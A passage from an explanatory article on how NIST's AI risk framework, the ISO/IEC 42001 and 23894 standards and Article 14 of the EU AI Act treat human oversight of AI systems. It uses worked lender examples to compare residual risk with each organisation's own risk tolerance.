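# How risk management frameworks treat human oversight and intervention in AI systems

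## What human oversight is and what a risk management framework does

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means the arrangements by which people monitor an AI system, understand its output and can act on what they see. A radiologist who checks an AI tool's reading of a brain scan takes part in oversight, as does a hospital safety officer who tracks the tool's errors each month. An intervention is an act that changes what a system does or what follows from its output, such as overriding a result, stopping the system or withdrawing it from use. The provider and the deployer share the duty to arrange oversight and intervention. The provider is the organisation that develops a system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system in its own work.

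Laws, standards and official guidance on AI risk nearly all call for human oversight, but they disagree about how much of it a system needs and who decides. Understanding that disagreement requires some terms from risk management and from the older study of automation, and a fair number of those terms have less settled meanings than they appear to.

### The steps of risk management

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a widely used voluntary framework for AI risk, now under revision. NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023) defines risk as a combination of the probability of an event and the size of its consequences. Managing risk takes four steps. An organisation first identifies what could go wrong, and for whom, in a given context of use, meaning the task, the setting, the users and the people affected. It then assesses how likely and how serious each harm is. Third,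 it treats the risk by mitigating it, transferring it to someone else, avoiding it or accepting it, the options listed in NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023). Finally, it monitors the result, because systems and their surroundings change, and repeats the process in light of what it finds. NIST calls this work "map", "measure" and "manage", and uses "govern" for the policies and responsibilities around it.

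The risk management cycle continues throughout a system's life, from planning and design through testing and use to retirement. Human oversight can serve as both risk treatment and monitoring. A reviewer who catches errors lowers the risk, and she may also be the first to notice that errors are increasing.

Suppose a lender's AI system screens 10,000 loan applications a year and, without human review, would wrongly refuse 200 of them. Those 200 refusals, and the harm they cause, are the inherent risk, which is the risk before any safeguard, including human oversight, is counted. If a loan officer rechecks the refusals and reverses 150 of the wrong ones, the remaining 50 are the residual risk, which is the risk left after treatment. The lender compares the residual risk with its risk tolerance, the amount of risk it is ready to bear, which NIST expressly declines to prescribe. If the officer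 reverses only 20, the residual risk is 180, and a lender that recorded 50 because it had a reviewer on staff would be comparing the wrong figure with its tolerance.

The meaning of "inherent" risk can differ between frameworks. In the *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which the Federal Reserve and two other US banking agencies issued jointly in April 2026, a model's inherent risk reflects its complexity, its assumptions and the quality of its data. The agencies treat the model's purpose and its weight in the bank's decisions as separate factors. The lender's 200 wrongful refusals would depend on all of these.

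### Four kinds of text

Organisations can adopt whichever parts of a voluntary framework, such as NIST's, suit their needs. A certifiable standard, such as ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems, is also voluntary, but it sets requirements that an outside auditor can check before issuing a certificate, and customers can insist on the certificate. A statute is binding on everyone within its scope and carries penalties. The leading example is the EU AI Act, and its Article 14 requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, the classes subject to the Act's strictest requirements short of a ban.

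Supervisory guidance is harder to classify because it comes from a regulator that already inspects the firms it addresses, so even a mild suggestion can carry weight. The US banking agencies tried to limit that weight in their April guidance by stating that the guidance sets no enforceable standards and that non-compliance will not lead to supervisory criticism. In a footnote, however, they kept the option to act against violations of law and against unsafe practices that stem from poor management of model risk.

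The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, announced the same guidance in its bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026). The bulletin leaves generative and agentic AI out of scope. Seven months later, on 4 November, OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026) introduced a framework for the agency's own examiners that covers those systems. "Super intelligence" has been the US federal government's name for all AI since September 2026. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), reads the framework as establishing no supervisory expectations for banks.

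### Oversight, explanation, audit, accountability

In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define human oversight as a deliberate activity that aims to mitigate the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. A colleague who happens to spot a mistake doesn't meet this definition, because somebody has to assign people to the role, train them and give them a place in the organisation. Oversight is effective if it makes harm less likely or less severe. The least demanding form is taking over when the system fails. It is harder to detect and override wrong outputs, and harder still to override only the wrong ones, so that the person and system together do better than either would alone.

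Gaube and colleagues also place oversight at several levels of an organisation. A radiologist corrects a single report in real time. A system designer looks at many cases together, sees performance drift and retrains the system. A compliance officer orders retraining based on reports from patients. *Secure human oversight of AI* (2025) uses the term in the narrower, more usual sense of personnel who oversee a system while it runs. In NIST's *Descriptions of AI Actor Tasks*, "Governance and Oversight" instead means the work of senior management and the board.

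Explanation, audit and redress are easy to confuse with oversight. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), written by a High-Level Expert Group on AI, makes oversight one of seven requirements and places explanation under transparency, and audit and redress under accountability. An explanation may help an overseer, and Gaube and colleagues think it may be a prerequisite for oversight. But the separation is sound, because an applicant who is told clearly why a system refused her still has no power over the system.

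Auditing is closer to human oversight. An auditor examines a system or its controls, usually afterwards and from outside. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) excludes after-the-fact auditing from its account of human involvement but includes a person who reads the logs every week and can then adjust the system. The difference is the power to change a system still in use, so an auditor who can only file a report has not intervened.

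Accountability concerns who must answer for an outcome, and an overseer can make that less clear. Gaube and colleagues warn of an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to prevent it. *Humanwashing* (2026), a critique of how people talk about oversight, takes up the older and harsher charge that oversight policies let public agencies adopt flawed algorithms and escape blame for the damage.

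### In the loop, on the loop, in command

The Expert Group's guidelines describe three forms of oversight. Human-in-the-loop means that people can intervene in every decision cycle of a system, which the group thought was often neither possible nor desirable. Human-on-the-loop means that people can intervene while the system is being designed and can monitor its operation. Human-in-command means that people can oversee the system's activity as a whole, including its wider social and legal effects, and can decide whether, when and how to use it.

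Most writers now use "human in the loop" and "human on the loop" more strictly than the Expert Group does. A human in the loop must approve each output before it takes effect, while a human on the loop watches the system act by itself and can step in. The Expert Group's definition of in-the-loop also includes someone who can intervene in every cycle but need not, who would be on the loop under the stricter usage.

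Baum and Laux give further examples of this confusion. Computer scientists call a person "in the loop" when she labels training examples for a learning system, and they say the same of a manager who could in theory override a hiring recommendation. Baum and Laux propose asking what happens if the person does nothing. She is a gate, and in the loop, if the system then produces no output, and a switch, and on the loop, if the output goes ahead anyway. The answer can differ between decisions made by the same system, so a single label may not fit the whole system. Their example is a self-driving car that needs the driver's confirmation to change lanes, picks its own route unless the driver overrides it, and brakes in an emergency faster than anyone could react. The driver is a gate for lane changes and a switch for routing, while a person can influence emergency braking only beforehand, through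 the settings.

### Levels of automation

The idea that human involvement comes in fixed steps goes back to research on the remote control of submersibles. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) studied how an operator's control over these vehicles and their manipulators and sensors varies with the degree of automation. Their work produced a ten-level scale, which later authors have reworded and regrouped many times. An appendix to the National Academies' *Leveraging Unmanned Systems for Coast Guard Missions* (2020) gives a version from the American Bureau of Shipping, which sets safety rules for ships.

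| Level | What the computer does | Bureau's group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help; the person decides and acts | Manual |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options | Smart |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Smart |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Smart |
| 5 | Carries out the suggestion if the person approves | Smart |
| 6 | Allows limited time for a veto, then acts | Semi-autonomy |
| 7 | Acts, then informs the person | Semi-autonomy |
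| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request | Autonomy |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if the computer decides to | Autonomy |
| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person | Autonomy |

Baum and Laux point out that the otherwise gradual scale changes sharply between levels 5 and 6. At level 5 the system acts only if a person approves, while at level 6 it acts unless the person objects. The American Bureau of Shipping uses "human in the loop" for levels 6 and 7, where Baum and Laux would say the human is no longer in the loop.

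Other schemes in the same appendix conflict on the same point. The certification agency Bureau Veritas calls a function "delegated" if a human must confirm its decisions. For the UK Marine Industries Alliance, "delegated" means that the operator has a certain time to object, after which the vessel acts. A shipowner who bought a vessel using one definition and trained its crew using the other would have a serious problem. The UK code also warns that levels may differ between functions on the same ship, which is the same difficulty as with the self-driving car.

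Fixed levels appeal to people who draft rules because a rule can match a class of use to a level. However, a level only shows who acts by default, not whether the person knows enough to act well.

### Eight seconds per decision

If a reviewer must approve every output before it takes effect and has eight seconds for each, she gets through 450 an hour. She is in the loop under any strict definition, at level 5 of the scale, but eight seconds may be too little time for her to oversee anything.

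*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) takes from earlier research four conditions that an effective overseer must meet: causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. The reviewer has causal power because her refusal stops an output. Epistemic access means understanding the situation well enough, which depends on the task. Eight seconds is enough to check that a parcel label matches an address, but far too little to review a forty-page medical file. Self-control is command over her own actions, and fitting intentions include the will to do the job diligently. Both would be harder to maintain by the four-hundredth approval, and harder still if her employer counts refusals against her.

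Baum and Laux conclude that someone who clicks "approve" without real judgement is in the loop but is not an overseer. They note that Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation, restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing", and that a perfunctory human step might be enough to avoid the restriction as worded. Article 14 of the AI Act requires effective oversight, which a person on the loop with time, training and the power to halt the system may provide better than a hurried reviewer. Baum and Laux define oversight as an on-the-loop role in every case, so a careful approver holds two roles at once. This distinction seems unnecessary in practice, because an approver who reads each file and stops the bad ones is reducing risk.

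Even a reviewer with an hour per file can suffer from automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. NIST notes that people often take AI systems to be more objective than humans, whether or not they are. Johannes Walter, a researcher interviewed in Andrews's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, observes that people also sometimes distrust a system that is right. An overseer who overrides sound outputs introduces errors, which in the lender's example would add to the residual risk.

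### Four answers to "how much?"

Those who write frameworks have answered the question of quantity in four ways.

Risk management frameworks can let each organisation decide how to handle human oversight. NIST asks organisations to define, assess and document their processes for human oversight in line with their own policies. This approach suits unforeseen uses, but it also allows an organisation with a high tolerance for risk to choose very little oversight.

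A framework can require oversight in proportion to risk and context, as Article 14 of the EU AI Act does. This outcome-based requirement sets a result and lets the organisation choose how to reach it. The organisation first judges how much oversight is enough, but an authority may later find that it judged badly.

Risk management frameworks can sort AI uses into risk tiers, which group uses of similar risk and attach a set of controls to each group. Once an organisation knows a use's tier, it knows which controls apply, so the debate shifts to how the tiers are drawn. In the examiner framework, which includes illustrative tiers, OCC (2026) suggests that classification may depend on the potential consequences, how much agency the bank hands over and the degree of human oversight. Counting oversight when assigning tiers risks circular reasoning. A use could be placed in a low tier because somebody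 watches it closely, and then seem to need little watching because its tier is low.

Frameworks can also specify by rule what people must do. Andrews reports that under the AI Act, two people should verify a biometric identification before the deployer acts on it. An inspector can check compliance by counting signatures, but the count doesn't show whether each person had enough time to verify the identification or only eight seconds.

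A single text can combine these answers. The AI Act defines a tier of high-risk systems, requires proportionate oversight within it, and adds the two-person rule for one kind of use. Which answer a text adopts doesn't depend on its legal force. A binding statute could leave the amount of oversight to each organisation, and a voluntary standard could prescribe how many minutes a reviewer spends on each file.

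## Oversight left to the organisation: the NIST framework and the ISO standards

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) is the best-known text that leaves the amount of human oversight to each organisation. NIST wrote it for every sector and every use of AI. Its core divides four functions (govern, map, measure and manage) into categories and then into numbered subcategories, each a sentence or two describing something a well-run organisation has in place. GOVERN 3.2, MAP 2.2, MAP 3.4 and MAP 3.5 deal most directly with oversight, while MANAGE 2.4 covers the power to switch a system off. NIST also publishes a Playbook of suggestions for the subcategories and invites readers to borrow "as many – or as few" of the suggestions as apply to their case.

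### Roles, documents, skills and processes

An organisation that meets GOVERN 3.2 has policies and procedures that "define and differentiate roles and responsibilities for human-AI configurations and oversight". A human-AI configuration is a way of dividing work between people and a system. In the Playbook, NIST mainly stresses separating the people who oversee a system from the people who use it. A loan officer who works from a system's recommendations is a user, but the lender has to decide and record whether she also oversees it. Otherwise, everyone may assume that somebody else is watching the error rate. NIST also suggests proficiency standards and training for both operation and oversight, and a procedure for recording what happens under each configuration.

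The Playbook also advises organisations to define their human-AI configurations in relation to their risk tolerance. In this passage, the term covers only mostly human teams that count the AI system as a member, which would leave out a system that runs alone. Elsewhere NIST uses it for everything from full autonomy to full manual control, and this wider meaning is more useful.

Under MAP 2.2, the organisation documents the system's knowledge limits, meaning the conditions beyond which its output is no longer reliable, and how people may use and oversee that output. The document has to help those who make decisions with the system. Writing it is difficult because it requires both the provider's knowledge of what data went into the system and the deployer's knowledge of who will use it and on whom. NIST acknowledges that developers often have no information about how others will use their system,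 and that they may not disclose how they measured its risks. MAP 2.2 does not specify whether the provider or the deployer should write the document.

For MAP 2.2, NIST's *Map*, the Playbook chapter on the Map function, suggests testing human-AI configurations under close to real conditions and checking whether end users understand the output correctly. Such a test might show that loan officers misread a score of 0.7 as a 70 per cent chance of repayment, an error that more review time would not correct.

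MAP 3.4 also has the organisation define, assess and document its processes for making sure operators and practitioners are proficient. NIST gives the example of physicians, who know medicine but rarely help design the system. It says the challenge in such settings is to draw on their knowledge without replacing it, rather than to educate them about AI. Several of its suggestions nevertheless involve educating people, such as training materials on known limitations and certification procedures for operating a system in a defined context. The two positions are compatible if the training is narrow enough. A doctor can use a neural network without knowing how it learns, but she needs to know if it misreads images from an older make of scanner. NIST also wants designers to flag features that could trigger selective adherence, the habit of following a system's advice mainly when it fits what one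 already believes.

Under MAP 3.5, the provision on oversight itself, an organisation's processes for human oversight are to be "defined, assessed, and documented in accordance with organizational policies". Defining a process means settling who reviews what, when, and with what power to change it. Documenting it allows someone else to check it. Only assessment bears on whether the oversight works, and the Playbook is firmer than usual about it. For high-stakes settings and systems that an organisation deems high-risk, NIST calls it "of vital importance" to evaluate the effectiveness of oversight procedures before deployment. It also suggests evaluating oversight practices for validity and reliability, and retesting them after extensive changes. NIST's reading list for MAP 3.5 includes Ben Green's 2021 critique of policies that require human oversight of government algorithms.

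MAP 3.5 and the suggestions attached to it are all optional. NIST states that the actions in the core "do not constitute a checklist" and that some organisations may select from among the categories and subcategories.

NIST describes the framework as non-prescriptive and focused on outcomes rather than one-size-fits-all requirements. That description fits some subcategories better than others. An organisation can meet MAP 3.5 by having a process and assessing it, without reducing harm to anyone. MEASURE 1.2, which covers regular assessment of how well existing controls work, comes closer to describing an outcome. So does MEASURE 2.6, under which an organisation demonstrates that a system is safe and that its residual risk doesn't exceed the organisation's risk tolerance. A system can fail to meet MEASURE 2.6, but the organisation sets the risk tolerance itself.

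### From fully autonomous to fully manual

In Appendix C of the framework, NIST states that human-AI configurations "can span from fully autonomous to fully manual". A system may decide by itself, defer to a human expert, or give a human decision-maker an additional opinion. Some systems, such as a model that improves video compression, may need no human oversight, while others may specifically require it.

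The compression example is well chosen. A poorly compressed film annoys its viewers, who will notice the problem without an appointed overseer, and nobody could usefully approve each frame. A framework that demanded a human reviewer for every AI system would waste a good deal of money on cases like this. But whether compression needs oversight depends on the context. The same model applied to a hospital's ultrasound recordings could blur the detail a doctor is looking for, and the hospital would want somebody to check.

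Appendix C also indicates that NIST left the amount of human oversight open because it did not know the answer. It describes human roles in oversight as an issue that merits more research, and the Playbook repeats that questions remain about how to configure people and automation. NIST notes that in some tasks involving perceptual judgement, the AI part of a team can amplify human biases, making decisions more biased than those of either the person or the system alone, while well-organised teams can do better than either. If adding a person can make decisions worse, a general instruction to add people would be poor advice. This is a good argument for caution in 2023, but it weakens as evidence comes in about which arrangements work.

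NIST's one suggestion for gathering that evidence is that data about how often and why people overrule a system in use "may be useful to collect and analyze". A lender that does not record how many wrongful refusals its loan officer reverses cannot calculate its residual risk, so it cannot tell whether that risk is within its tolerance. It seems odd that NIST puts this so tentatively, in an appendix, when the comparison in MEASURE 2.6 relies on such data wherever human review is a safeguard.

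Override counts are hard to interpret on their own. An officer who reverses very few refusals may be working with an excellent system or may have stopped reading the files, while one who reverses many may be letting bad loans through. To find out, the lender has to have someone establish the right decision for a sample of files without seeing what the system or the officer decided. NIST also says that the degree to which people have the power and incentive to challenge AI output needs further study. If an officer's manager complains each time she overrides the system, an override rate close to zero is little evidence that the system works well.

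### Who sets the tolerance

How much oversight is enough under this framework depends on the organisation's risk tolerance. NIST tells organisations to follow existing laws and guidelines on risk criteria and tolerance where their sector has any. Where it has none, they "should define reasonable risk tolerance", but the framework does not define "reasonable".

The subcategories build on that choice. Under MAP 1.5 the organisation determines and documents its risk tolerances. Under GOVERN 1.3 it uses them to decide how much risk management activity is needed, and GOVERN 2.3 makes executive leadership responsible for decisions about AI risk. The Playbook advises management to declare its tolerances openly and to set in advance a maximum level of risk, above which the organisation will not deploy a system or will retire it early. NIST also recommends combining the likely impact of each system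 with its probability, for example on a red, amber and green scale, and giving higher-risk systems more oversight. An organisation that follows this advice sets its own risk tiers. These might look much like the tiers in a government directive, but the organisation can change them whenever it likes.

If a system presents unacceptable risk, such as severe harm that is already occurring, NIST says that development and deployment should stop safely until the organisation can manage the risk. Decisions about whether to proceed should be independent of anyone's financial or reputational stake in the outcome. If mapping the risks proves prohibitively difficult, the Playbook suggests that the organisation consider not proceeding. These are sensible safeguards against self-deception, but the organisation applies them itself and does not need outside approval.

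The case for letting organisations set their own risk tolerance is fairly strong. NIST could not have picked one number that suited a film studio, a hospital and a bank. A small firm has fewer people to spare than a large one. Tolerances also change as systems and social norms change, so a figure in a national framework would soon be out of date.

The idea of tolerance as a readiness to bear risk comes from general risk management, where a company that builds a factory on a flood plain stands to lose its own factory. The idea fits AI systems less well because the losses often fall on other people. NIST observes that residual risk directly affects end users and the individuals and communities concerned. A lender that tolerates 190 wrongful refusals a year gives up some profitable business, but the 190 applicants go without their loans and had no part in setting the figure.

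GOVERN 5.1 of the NIST framework covers feedback from outside the team that built or deployed the system, and the Playbook recommends involving communities that may suffer negative effects. But under MEASURE 1.3, which covers regular assessments, organisations consult affected communities "as necessary per organizational risk tolerance". An organisation with a high risk tolerance could therefore conclude that it has less need to consult these communities, including people who would object to that tolerance.

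### Two lenders with the same system

Suppose a credit union and an online lender buy the same screening system and each receive 10,000 applications a year. At each firm, the system refuses 3,000 applications, 200 of them wrongly. A loan officer takes 20 minutes to review a refusal and catches three in four of the wrongful refusals she reviews. The credit union's board has decided that it can tolerate 60 wrongful refusals a year. The online lender competes on price and has settled on a limit of 190.

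| | Credit union | Online lender |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerance, wrongful refusals a year | 60 | 190 |
| Refusals reviewed | All 3,000 | A random 300 |
| Review time a year | 1,000 hours | 100 hours |
| Wrongful refusals reversed | 150 | About 15 |
| Residual risk, wrongful refusals a year | 50 | About 185 |
| Within its own tolerance | Yes | Yes |

Both firms write down who reviews which files and what the reviewer may change. Each quarter, a second officer at each firm rechecks some of the reviewed files to see how many errors the first one missed, and the firm keeps the results. Their oversight processes are defined, assessed and documented in line with their own policies, so both satisfy MAP 3.5. On these figures, both could also make the comparison in MEASURE 2.6 and pass. Yet the online lender makes about 135 more wrongful refusals a year than the other firm.

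The online lender's review of a random sample of 300 files is a decent way to estimate how often the system goes wrong, and it would show a sudden rise in errors. But the 100 hours spent on it go mostly to monitoring and do very little to treat the risk. The lender may well describe the arrangement to customers as "human oversight", and that description would be true.

Suppose the credit union's officers start to hurry and reverse only 20 wrongful refusals instead of 150. The credit union's residual risk rises to 180, three times its tolerance, which is a serious problem under its own policy. The online lender has no such problem under its policy, even though its residual risk is 185 and its applicants are slightly worse off. A framework that measures each organisation against its own tolerance can show whether the organisation is staying within the limit it set, but not which of two organisations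 protects people better. It also gives an organisation some reason to set a high tolerance.

If a regulator capped wrongful refusals at 100, NIST's advice to follow existing rules would require the online lender to lower its tolerance, and it would need to review about 2,000 files to comply. The regulator would then set the amount of oversight, and the framework would help the lender work out how to provide it.

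A lender that employs a reviewer but has no written oversight process would fall short of MAP 3.5, as would one that has never checked whether its reviewer catches errors. These failings are common enough to make the provision worth having. A lender with a tolerance of 200 is a harder case. It could argue that its system needs no human review, citing Appendix C for the principle that some systems don't. It would then have no oversight process to define, unless it counted someone's monthly look at the totals as oversight.

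### Generative AI, critical infrastructure and the revision

NIST supplements the framework with profiles, which apply it to a technology or a sector. The Generative AI Profile, published in July 2024, covers systems that produce text, images and other content. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026) counts twelve risk areas and more than two hundred suggested actions in the profile. One of the twelve is human-AI configuration, which includes automation bias, over-reliance and emotional attachment to a system.

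The main addition for oversight is a set of five actions under GOVERN 3.2. *Human Oversight for Generative AI*, a newsletter article for company directors and lawyers, lists their subjects as independent evaluation, organisational roles, acceptable use, user feedback and recourse, and threat modelling (working out in advance how a system could be misused or attacked). The article argues that these actions make oversight easier to test than a general promise of human review. That seems right, because a board can ask to see an independent evaluation or the acceptable use policy, whereas the claim that "a human reviews the output" is hard to verify and, for a chatbot that answers thousands of people at once, probably false.

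The five actions, however, focus on the period before release and on complaints afterwards, and have little to do with a person reading individual outputs. This focus reflects how NIST developed the profile. Its public working group concentrated on governance, content provenance, testing before deployment and disclosure of incidents, according to the introduction reprinted in Open Casebook's *Risk Assessment and Mitigation in AI Compliance*. NIST said that future revisions would add more subcategories, risks and actions.

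A profile for critical infrastructure, such as power grids and water supply, is at a much earlier stage. Sheh and Stanley (2026), in *Concept Note*, announced on 7 April that NIST would develop one. They list eight examples of AI systems with features that make them more trustworthy, and people have an explicit part in two. One is an optimisation system that alerts human supervisors when conditions turn bad, so that they can take further measures. The other is a system for monitoring compliance and risk that keeps a human in the loop. The remaining examples rely on engineering: tested guardrails for AI agents that respond to cyberattacks by themselves, for instance, and fail-safe controllers for robots and vehicles. (An AI agent is a system that takes actions through tools in pursuit of a goal, over many steps.)

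That balance makes sense for the sector. Equipment that protects a power line has to act in a fraction of a second, too fast for a supervisor to approve each action. Sheh and Stanley therefore stress fail-safe operation and graceful degradation, in which a system under strain loses performance gradually instead of collapsing. The human role then begins with the alert, and the supervisor needs enough time and information to act on it. How the profile will handle this is still undecided. In April NIST was inviting operators, suppliers and others, through its *Concept Note* page, to join a community of interest that would give the agency feedback.

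NIST is also revising the framework itself. In 2023 it expected to hold a formal review by 2028, but the revision was brought forward for political reasons. According to a notice above NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023), the White House AI Action Plan of July 2025 told the agency to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* web page describes version 1.0 as "being revised" but gives no date for the new text. NIST will update the Playbook once the framework is finished.

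Human oversight is not on the White House's list of topics, but the revision could still affect it. GOVERN 3.2, which covers oversight roles, belongs to a category whose heading is about workforce diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility. NIST will have to rewrite that heading or move the subcategory. Even if the wording of GOVERN 3.2 stays the same, organisations that cite it by number in their policies might have to update those references.

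### ISO/IEC 42001 and ISO/IEC 23894

Like NIST, the international standards bodies ISO and IEC leave the amount of oversight to the organisation, but they add an outside check. Their standard ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures through which an organisation governs its AI. As in ISO's standards for information security and quality, the organisation plans its controls, operates them, checks the results and corrects what went wrong.

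Several of the main clauses bear on oversight. Clause 5 requires top management to assign roles and authority, and Clause 7 covers staff competence. Clause 6.1 is the most important for the amount of oversight. It requires the organisation to set criteria that separate acceptable from unacceptable risk, assess its risks against them, and decide how to treat those risks. The organisation must also assess how its systems could affect individuals, groups and society.

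To treat the risks, the organisation compares its controls with Annex A, where Dhiman counts thirty-eight controls under nine objectives. Several could involve oversight, including those on roles, monitoring a system in operation, event logs and responsible use. The guidance on responsible use in Annex B is the most specific. It advises the organisation to determine at which stages of the lifecycle to build in human oversight, and mentions reviewers who check outputs and have authority to override them. It also recommends training overseers in their duties and in the system's instructions. Neither the controls nor the guidance specifies how many outputs a reviewer should see or how long to spend on each. An organisation may also omit an Annex A control if it records a justification.

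ISO/IEC 23894 is a companion text on risk management. Dhiman describes it as adapting ISO 31000 to AI. NIST also adapted part of its definition of risk from ISO 31000, which is a general standard. ISO/IEC 23894 is guidance, so an organisation cannot be certified for following it. Its list of possible risk sources includes the level of automation, which gives an organisation a reason to ask how much a system does without a person. The organisation uses the answer to assess risk against its own criteria, as it would under NIST's framework.

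An accredited body can certify an organisation to ISO/IEC 42001, typically for three years with an annual audit. The certificate attests that the organisation's management system meets the standard, not that a particular AI system is safe or that anyone oversees it well. Dhiman stresses that the standard governs the organisation's processes, while context, contracts or the law must define high or unacceptable risk. He warns that the popular tables matching ISO clauses to NIST functions and articles of the EU AI Act hide such differences by suggesting that an organisation which has satisfied one text has more or less satisfied the others. This warning doesn't depend on his own scheme for combining the three, which is conceptual and which he has not tested in the field.

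Both lenders could obtain the certificate. An auditor would ask the online lender for its risk criteria, impact assessment, review procedure and records of the reviews. If the procedure called for 300 reviews and the records showed 40, the auditor could report that the lender does not follow its own procedure. This is an advantage over a voluntary framework that nobody checks, since one of the likelier ways for oversight to fail is that the process exists only on paper. But if all 300 reviews were in order, the auditor would have little basis for objecting that there should have been 3,000. The auditor could question whether the lender took the refused applicants seriously in its impact assessment, but the lender would still choose the tolerance.

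ISO and IEC plan to publish separate guidance on human oversight of AI systems, ISO/IEC 42105. It could help organisations with matters that ISO/IEC 42001 treats briefly, such as what overseers need to know and how to test whether they are effective. The guidance would contain recommendations rather than requirements, so an auditor could not refuse the online lender an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate merely for departing from it.

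## Oversight in proportion to risk, autonomy and context: Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act ties human oversight of a high-risk AI system to the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The Act classifies assessing people's creditworthiness as a high-risk use. A lender with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate chooses for itself how many wrongful refusals it will tolerate, but that choice will no longer settle how much oversight its system needs once Article 14 applies.

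The European Commission's *Article 14*, an online edition of the provision, reflects the law as of 27 July 2026. That month the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments, postponed the article's application and changed several surrounding provisions, but did not change the article's wording.

### What the provider must design for

Under paragraph 1, the provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. A credit-screening system that shows the loan officer only the word "refuse" fails this requirement, because even a diligent officer cannot tell a wrong refusal from a right one without redoing the whole assessment. A provider can still satisfy paragraph 1 if its customers oversee the system badly, because the paragraph only requires that effective oversight be possible.

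Under paragraph 2, human oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, whether a system is used as intended or misused in ways the provider could reasonably foresee. This applies in particular to risks that persist despite the Act's other requirements for high-risk systems, such as those on data quality, accuracy and cybersecurity. Oversight therefore does not replace those requirements. If poor training data leads a lending system to refuse creditworthy applicants from one district, the provider has to address the problem in the data and cannot just tell lenders to watch for wrongful refusals there.

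Article 14(3) requires oversight measures to be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use" of the system. Autonomy concerns how much the system does without a person. A system that drafts a recommendation is less autonomous than one that sends the refusal letter. Context can change the stakes even if the software stays the same, since a wrong credit score harms an applicant more when she wants a mortgage than when she wants a phone contract.

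The provider can build oversight measures into the system before sale, when this is technically feasible, or identify measures for the deployer to carry out. For example, it could build in software that holds back a loan refusal until an officer has opened the file, or it could specify that the lender should limit each officer to twenty files a day. The provider may use either type of measure or both, so on a literal reading it could build in nothing and leave everything to the deployer. Paragraph 1 would make that hard to defend wherever an obvious built-in measure was available.

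Paragraph 5 adds a two-person check for remote biometric identification.

### Five abilities

Paragraph 4 turns from the system to the people who oversee it. The provider must supply the system in such a way that they are able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to:

- understand its capacities and limitations, monitor it, and detect and deal with anomalies;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
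- decide not to use it in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation or bring it to a safe halt.

The five abilities in paragraph 4 cover much of what an effective overseer needs. Overriding and halting provide causal power, and understanding and interpretation provide epistemic access. Fitting intentions, such as diligence, are missing from the list, probably because a provider can do little about them. They depend on how the deployer treats its staff. An overseer could also have all five abilities but only eight seconds to review each file. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, addresses working conditions in *TechDispatch 2/2025* (2025). It examines the assumptions that operators are able to do the task and will have fitting intentions, among others, and recommends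 sufficient time for review and stable, fair working conditions.

The provision on automation bias is the weakest of the five, since people can know about a bias and still have it. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), the legal scholars Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier argue more broadly that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias, and they question whether a duty to enable awareness is enough. They want harmonised standards to draw on current research and to hold both providers and deployers accountable. That proposal could work without changing the Act, because somebody has to decide what "remain aware" means in practice, and testing whether overseers notice errors would be a reasonable interpretation.

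### The articles around it

Article 14 makes little sense without four other articles, two of them addressed to providers and two to deployers.

Article 9 requires the provider to run a risk management process throughout the system's lifecycle. The provider must first eliminate or reduce risks through design, as far as technically feasible. It must then adopt controls for the risks it cannot eliminate, and give deployers information and, where appropriate, training. The residual risk must be "judged acceptable", but Article 9 does not specify by whom. In practice the provider judges first, which gives it some of the discretion that organisations have under NIST's framework. Its judgement depends on its assumptions about oversight. If it assumes that officers will review every refusal, it may record a residual risk of 50 wrongful refusals a year at each lender, but a lender that reviews one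 refusal in ten would have about 185.

Article 13 requires instructions for use that describe the system's intended purpose, its accuracy and the known circumstances in which it creates risks. The instructions must also set out the oversight measures, including technical features that help deployers interpret the output. Most deployers will learn from these instructions what the provider expects their staff to do.

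Under Article 26, the deployer must use the system according to those instructions, assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. A loan officer who can override the system but whose manager routinely reverses her decisions lacks that authority. The same article leaves deployers free to organise their own staff and resources when they carry out the provider's measures.

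The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, weakened a related duty by rewriting Article 4 of the Act, on AI literacy. Providers and deployers must now take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, but they need not guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. Article 26 still sets a separate, stricter requirement for overseers, so a lender could not use the new Article 4 to excuse an untrained overseer.

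Article 27 requires some deployers to assess the impact on fundamental rights before they first use a system. It applies to public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and firms that use AI to assess creditworthiness or price life and health insurance. The assessment describes who is likely to be affected, in what ways, and how the deployer will implement human oversight. Both the credit union and the online lender would have to write one. A private company that screens job applicants usually would not, although recruitment is also a high-risk use. The Omnibus lets deployers refer to or reuse parts of their data protection impact assessment. This saves work, but a data protection assessment may contain little about whether a reviewer can catch errors.

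### A context that only the deployer knows

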